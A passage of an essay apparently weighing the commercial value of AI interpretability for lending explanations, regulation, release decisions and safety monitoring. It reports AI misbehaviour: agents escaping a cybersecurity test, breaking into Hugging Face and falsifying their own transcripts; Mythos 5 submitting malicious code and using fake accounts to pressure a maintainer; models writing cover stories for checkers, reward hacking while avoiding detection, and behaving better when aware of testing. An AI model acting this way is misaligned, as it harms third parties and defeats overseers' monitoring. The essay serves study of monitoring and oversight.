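| Internals | Possibly, after translation into factors | Potentially best, but incomplete so far | Hours of skilled work with the tracing methods of 2025 |

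For a mortgage, most banks would do best with the simple score. It gives the most accurate reasons at the lowest cost, and the bank can still use a language model for the tedious work. The bank gives up any extra accuracy that a language model might achieve by judging the whole file. The value of that accuracy limits how much a bank should spend on explaining a language model's decisions. If a bank lends $10 billion and loses 2% of it to defaults, a model that reduced those losses by a twentieth would save $10 million. The bank could sensibly spend part of that on better explanations, but it would choose explanations based on the model's internals only if attribution and testing couldn't meet the legal standard at a lower cost.

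Examining a model's internals may be more useful for checking the system as a whole than for explaining each refusal. A bank could pay once for an examination of how the model handles applications, use it to look for unlisted factors, and rely on attribution for individual notices. This would spread the cost over thousands of decisions, though the bank would have to repeat some of the work whenever it changed models.

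### Whether regulators ask for evidence from internals

No lender, insurer or health regulator is publicly known to have required evidence from a model's features or circuits, or to have accepted it as the explanation for a decision. The OCC framework allows such evidence, since a bank may choose how to test its systems, but this creates much less demand for it than a requirement would.

In 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents US state regulators, issued a model bulletin for insurers that many states have adopted. It calls for written policies, testing and records that a regulator can inspect. An insurer might include interpretability results in those records, but it can also comply using only conventional statistics and documentation.

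US health law contains a more direct incentive to explain. Software that advises doctors can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This exemption could be valuable to a developer because getting a device approved takes time and money. But a doctor can review a recommendation by looking at the patient's test results, the clinical guideline and the studies behind it. Few doctors could judge whether a set of features in a language model supported a diagnosis. Developers of software that does count as a device rely mainly on evidence of how well it performs.

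### How the legal standard could rise

Amodei's best reply is that the law already requires accuracy, and that regulators have tolerated explanations that take little work to produce partly because nobody has proved them wrong. Interpretability could provide that proof. Suppose a researcher examined an open-weight model used for lending and showed that it often refused people because of how they wrote, while the lender's notices gave their debts as the reason. The lender would have violated Regulation B as it stands. Other lenders would then want to know whether their own notices were accurate, and they might routinely use evidence from internals to find out.

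Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that the OCC's framework does too little about models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. It wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). A future CFPB could reissue the 2022 circular, which warned that lenders must be able to check post-hoc explanations. European courts might apply the Dun & Bradstreet ruling strictly to a company that had relied on a model's false account of its own decision.

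Federal policy in 2025 and 2026 has moved in the opposite direction, towards fewer documents and weaker expectations. That could change with an election or a scandal, and banks plan for longer than one administration. A developer might therefore treat interpretability as insurance against stricter rules, even if it earns little under the current ones.

A stricter standard wouldn't necessarily favour developers with good interpretability tools, though. If courts stopped accepting attribution and model-generated reasons, many lenders would return to the simple score, which would pass almost any test of accuracy. They would still use language models to read applications, but not to judge them. Evidence from internals would become valuable only if it met the new standard and the language model improved on the simple score enough to justify the extra cost.

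Lawmakers would also have to decide what to require. In the same essay, Amodei opposed mandatory scans of AI models because he thought the methods were too immature for anyone to know what such a law should require. Similarly, a court that wanted to rely on internals would need a way to decide whether a feature's label was correct, how much of the computation an explanation could leave out, and which expert to believe when two examined the same model and disagreed.

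If those problems were solved, the first developer able to provide acceptable evidence could have an advantage until its rivals caught up. It would also have to share that evidence with banks, auditors and perhaps courts, which closed developers have so far been reluctant to do.

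## Whether understanding lets a developer release stronger models sooner

A developer can finish training a model and still not know whether it is safe to release. Until it knows, it can't sell access to the model, and rivals may release theirs. If a tool that reads the model's internals could answer the question sooner than ordinary testing, it would be worth the revenue the developer would otherwise lose to the delay. The tool would have this value even if customers and courts didn't want explanations, because the developer needs the evidence for its own decision.

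Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports similar doubts at the two largest AI companies. More than two dozen sources say that many staff no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies have struggled to control them in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article can't establish how widespread the view is. But OpenAI confirmed that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back releases even if that hurt the company.

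Interpretability could shorten only some of these delays. Anthropic's spokesperson also mentioned delaying the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security, and interpretability research would not have made the company's computers harder to break into.

### What a delay might cost

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and at least 80% of it came from model versions less than six months old. Those versions earned about $13.4 billion, or $146 million a day. If delaying the next model cost Anthropic a tenth of that daily revenue, it would lose $14.6 million a day, or $0.9 billion over 60 days and $1.3 billion over 90. A team of 300 interpretability researchers costing $1 million each per year would pay for itself by preventing about 21 days of delay a year.

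The range of 60 to 90 days comes from Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which suggests waiting about that long before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposal concerns use inside the company, but it gives an idea of how long a serious safety delay might last.

The 10% figure is a guess, and the true share could be far lower. Customers would keep paying for the current model during the delay, so the developer might only postpone some sales. If its chips were already busy, a new model would partly replace revenue from the old one. If the loss were 1%, the delay would cost only about $90 to $130 million. The developer could also keep the model to itself and sell the work the model does. Mills reports that some people favour this, with outsiders getting access through products for business, science or maths.

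The share of daily revenue at risk could also be much higher. If a rival released a better model during the delay, some customers would switch and might not come back for a year or more. A company that uses each model to help build the next would also lose research time. If half the daily revenue were at risk, a delay of 60 to 90 days would cost $4.4 billion to $6.6 billion.

All these figures are for the whole delay, but a tool's value depends only on the days it saves. On the original assumption, a tool that cut ten days from a 60-day delay would be worth about $146 million, minus the value of any days that black-box tests could have saved for the same money.

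### Anthropic's new priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to explain fully how neural networks work. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to catch misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal, and to find the causes of misbehaviour that has already happened. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalise. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier.

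Anthropic's main reason is that black-box monitoring may stop working well. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The institute warns that some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops. Claude Mythos 5.2's unwritten reasoning is one sign of this, and Lindsey notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some of Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes write a "cover story" for whoever is checking.

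According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is working better. Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools of this kind, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

This is the best evidence so far that a frontier developer has a practical use for understanding model internals. The company that did most to promote full reverse-engineering has put its effort into problems that affect whether it can use and sell its models. But Lindsey's reasons concern safety, and since understanding model internals can't yet serve as the main defence, it can't be the main reason for releasing a model.

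### Looking inside before a release

When Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering the model's internals exposed misaligned behaviour that its ordinary tests had missed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that the steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate of misaligned behaviour may have been higher than the measured 8%.

In the audit of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to look for the same problem. The descriptions of the model's activations sometimes indicated that Claude was treating a situation as a test when its output didn't mention one. The researchers checked such findings in other ways, including by changing the prompt. They also had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents that could read the descriptions did better than the baselines and could find the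 problem even without the model's training data.

Sparse autoencoders have been harder to use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) explains that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which reflect syntax or choice of words. If 50 features are active at each word of a 1,000-word answer, there are 50,000 activations to interpret. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried averaging the activations over the whole answer, which would leave about 50. When a small Qwen model wrongly said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the ordinary features mostly concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature corresponded to wrong answers in number puzzles.

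Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the averaged features the better description of an answer 77% of the time. They were worse for telling one answer from nine others, succeeding 74% of the time against 95%, because they leave out specific phrases. An auditor who has a few days to check a model would probably still prefer the averaged features.

These audits still missed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real computer system during a cybersecurity test in January 2026. Anthropic didn't discover this until August, months after it had audited and released the model. The audit's tools could describe what Claude was doing in the transcripts that researchers examined, but nobody had selected the one from this test.

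Knowing about a fault doesn't always prevent an accident either. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed that summer's incidents on poor operational security and two tendencies in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm while pursuing a narrow task. It had already described both tendencies in documents that accompanied earlier models. Better containment would have prevented the damage even if nobody had understood where the tendencies came from.

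### Investigating what went wrong

Lindsey's team has also worked on Anthropic's investigations of these incidents, because they often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic found the incidents themselves by searching text. In the four cases covered by its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to real systems. Anthropic found three of them by searching 141,000 transcripts. After finding the fourth, it searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million matches. The review found no other cases as serious.

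Anthropic could hardly have searched stored activations on that scale. Suppose each transcript had 2,000 tokens and one layer of the model produced 8,000 numbers per token, at two bytes each. One transcript would take up 32 megabytes, and 481 million of them would fill about 15 million gigabytes. A probe that runs alongside the model avoids this problem because it only needs to save a score. Investigators can also recreate activations by running the old text through the same model, if they still have it.

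In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts, according to Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026). The agents had looked for ways to falsify the transcripts, and METR found small successful changes in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one.

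Henry concludes that the model looked unreadable because nobody had read its internal signals. That is a fair argument for recording those signals while agents work, especially when agents may edit their own transcripts. But OpenAI also said that its existing monitor of written reasoning, a black-box tool, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running, so the company could have stopped this attack without reading the model's internals.

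The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also had an incident that month, when Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access was deliberately on and the usual cyber safeguards were off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it.

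Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation to look for the cause of the attack. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also attacked in many situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. This useful evidence about the causes of the attack came from the model's actions, reasoning and answers alone.

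Those methods have not shown why later Claude models did better in the same scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. The answer matters a great deal for a release, because good behaviour that depends on recognising a test may disappear in ordinary use. Suppressing that awareness, as researchers did with Sonnet 4.5, would test this directly. Access to internals has a clearer advantage on this question than on any other these incidents raised.

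### Monitors that run all the time

A developer can release a model without proving it harmless by adding a monitor that catches dangerous use. Using the model's internals for this monitoring already saves money, as with Google's probes for Gemini, which screen for requests about cyberattacks.

Anthropic has published figures for its own system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). A check that takes little compute screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that takes more. The system combines probes on Claude's activations with separate models that read the text. It needs a fortieth of the computing power of Anthropic's baseline classifier, and it refused 0.05% of production traffic. It also held up well in more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it. Probes account for only part of the reduction in compute, because passing on only the suspicious cases would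 use less compute with any kind of classifier.

A developer that can't afford to screen every request may have to restrict a powerful model to a few trusted customers. Using the model's internals to make screening cheaper could therefore let the developer sell to everyone sooner. This is probably the most convincing example of internals already speeding up releases, though it requires little understanding of mechanisms, and Google and Anthropic can both do it.

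Misbehaviour by the model itself is harder to monitor than misuse, because it is rarer and developers have fewer real examples to learn from. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and one in a million goes badly wrong. A monitor that catches 80% of the bad cases and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest would raise about 5,000 alarms a day, eight of them real. Another model could review the alarms cheaply. But the monitor would still miss two serious cases a day, so the company would need other protections.

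Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) studies a more common fault, in which a model scores well without doing what its developer wanted. For example, it might copy a solution from memory when told to solve the problem itself. Goodfire found this in 50 to 96% of attempts across three leading open models and three standard tests for agents. It took the difference between average activations on simple, invented code examples and found an internal signal associated with cheating and avoiding detection. Probes for this signal caught cases that monitors that read the models' written reasoning had missed.

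Because Goodfire sells such tools, a developer would want to see the same results on its own models. If the results hold up, the probes could save time well before a release. A developer could pause training when the probes detect cheating, find the faulty task that rewards it, and fix the task before the cheating spreads. If a training run costs $200 million, stopping it a tenth of the way through rather than finding the problem at the end would save $180 million and most of the time a full run takes.

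### Goodfire inside OpenAI

OpenAI is now trying something similar. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, it announced agreements with four outside organisations. Three of them, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, specialise in evaluating AI systems. The fourth is Goodfire, which OpenAI had earlier considered buying.

Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. The main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers to use in improving safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

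That makes the agreement less useful as independent oversight but better evidence of commercial value, because a company that only wanted a good report from an outsider would have little reason to let the outsider debug its training runs. OpenAI evidently thinks Goodfire can find problems its own staff might miss or take longer to find. Neither company had published results by early December, so it is too soon to know whether the work has saved any time.

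The link to earlier releases is also indirect. OpenAI says the first assessments concern models during training and internal use. They complement its safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Apollo, for instance, will assess whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to work against their developers, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Evidence from Goodfire could strengthen a safety case, but OpenAI hasn't committed to releasing a model sooner because of it.

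The assessors also work under restrictions. Altman promised outsiders "employee-like access" in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who say the programme falls well short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The restrictions matter more for public trust than for debugging, since Goodfire mainly needs access to the models.

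### When a finding causes the delay

Looking inside a model may also reveal a reason not to release it. Anthropic's test of Sonnet 4.5 had found 0% misalignment, but the rate was 8% in the steering experiment, and Anthropic could no longer trust the test. A developer that cared only about speed would have been better off not running the experiment.

A rough calculation shows how reliable a tool must be before it speeds up releases. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a dangerous hidden tendency. Its tool finds such a tendency 70% of the time when one exists, and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when none does. The chance that a model with a clean result is still dangerous is

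(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.78 ≈ 7.7%.

If the developer is willing to release at a risk of 10%, it can release the model after a clean result. If its limit is 1%, a clean result would still leave the risk too high to release the model. An alarm, which it would get 22% of the time, would raise the estimated risk to about 64% and give the developer a new problem to investigate, so at that limit the tool can only cause delay. For a clean result to bring the risk below 1%, the tool would have to find more than 96% of dangerous tendencies.

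Lindsey says Anthropic's tools can't yet be a primary line of defence, which suggests that a clean result from them would not be enough to clear a powerful model. The tools are good at finding possible problems, which researchers can then check by other means, but less good at ruling problems out. A careful developer should therefore expect them to delay some releases for now. The same research could speed up releases later if the tools became reliable enough to clear a model. However, one researcher told Mills that models much smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", and a tool that such a model could deceive would be no help, even if it had been accurate on earlier models.

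Delaying a dangerous model can still save the developer money. If the developer had to withdraw the model after release, it would lose the same sales and some of its customers' trust, and it might have to pay for the damage. OpenAI began talks with Goodfire while it was trying to explain breaches that had already happened, and finding the fault beforehand would have cost it much less. But the benefit comes from fewer accidents, and a rival that takes more risks could still release its model first.

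### What rules for frontier models ask for

Governments could change this calculation by making release depend on safety evidence. As of early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. A block would depend on whether the model is dangerous, and a developer could argue that it isn't with or without evidence from internals.

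The MONITOR Act would reward faster evidence most, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator's doubts could then delay a release, just as the developer's own doubts do now. If the regulator accepted evidence from activations, a developer with good tools might get approval weeks before a rival, and each week is worth about $100 million by the earlier estimate. But a regulator is unlikely to rely heavily on a method that Anthropic itself doesn't treat as a main defence.

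The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That would make preventing accidents more valuable, whatever method a developer used. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so it gives developers less reason to pay for new kinds of evidence.

Amodei's November proposals call for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. Interpretability could contribute to all of these, but none depends on it. His suggested wait of 60 to 90 days would remove part of the advantage of better interpretability tools, because they wouldn't shorten a fixed wait, though they could help a developer learn more during it. Anthropic also drafted a bill, which leaked in October. It was a variation on the FRONTIER Act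 that would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted it was better than passing nothing.

The most important of those state laws is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Evidence from a model's internals could help show that it had done this, but the law lets developers choose their methods. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than a two-hour delay costs in the earlier example, so fines alone give a developer little reason to buy better tools.

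The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models could pose the greatest risks agree to assess those risks and report on them to the EU's AI Office before releasing a model. The code's examples of suitable evaluations include benchmarks, simulations and attempts to break the model's safeguards. The code doesn't require developers to explain a model's features or circuits before releasing it.

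None of these rules is known to require evidence from internals, so for now such evidence helps a developer legally only if it helps produce a better safety result. The SAFE AI Act's plan to put government evaluators inside AI companies could change this in practice. Evaluators with access to activations would probably want to use them, and a developer whose tools already worked on its latest model could get through the evaluation faster than one that had to build them first.
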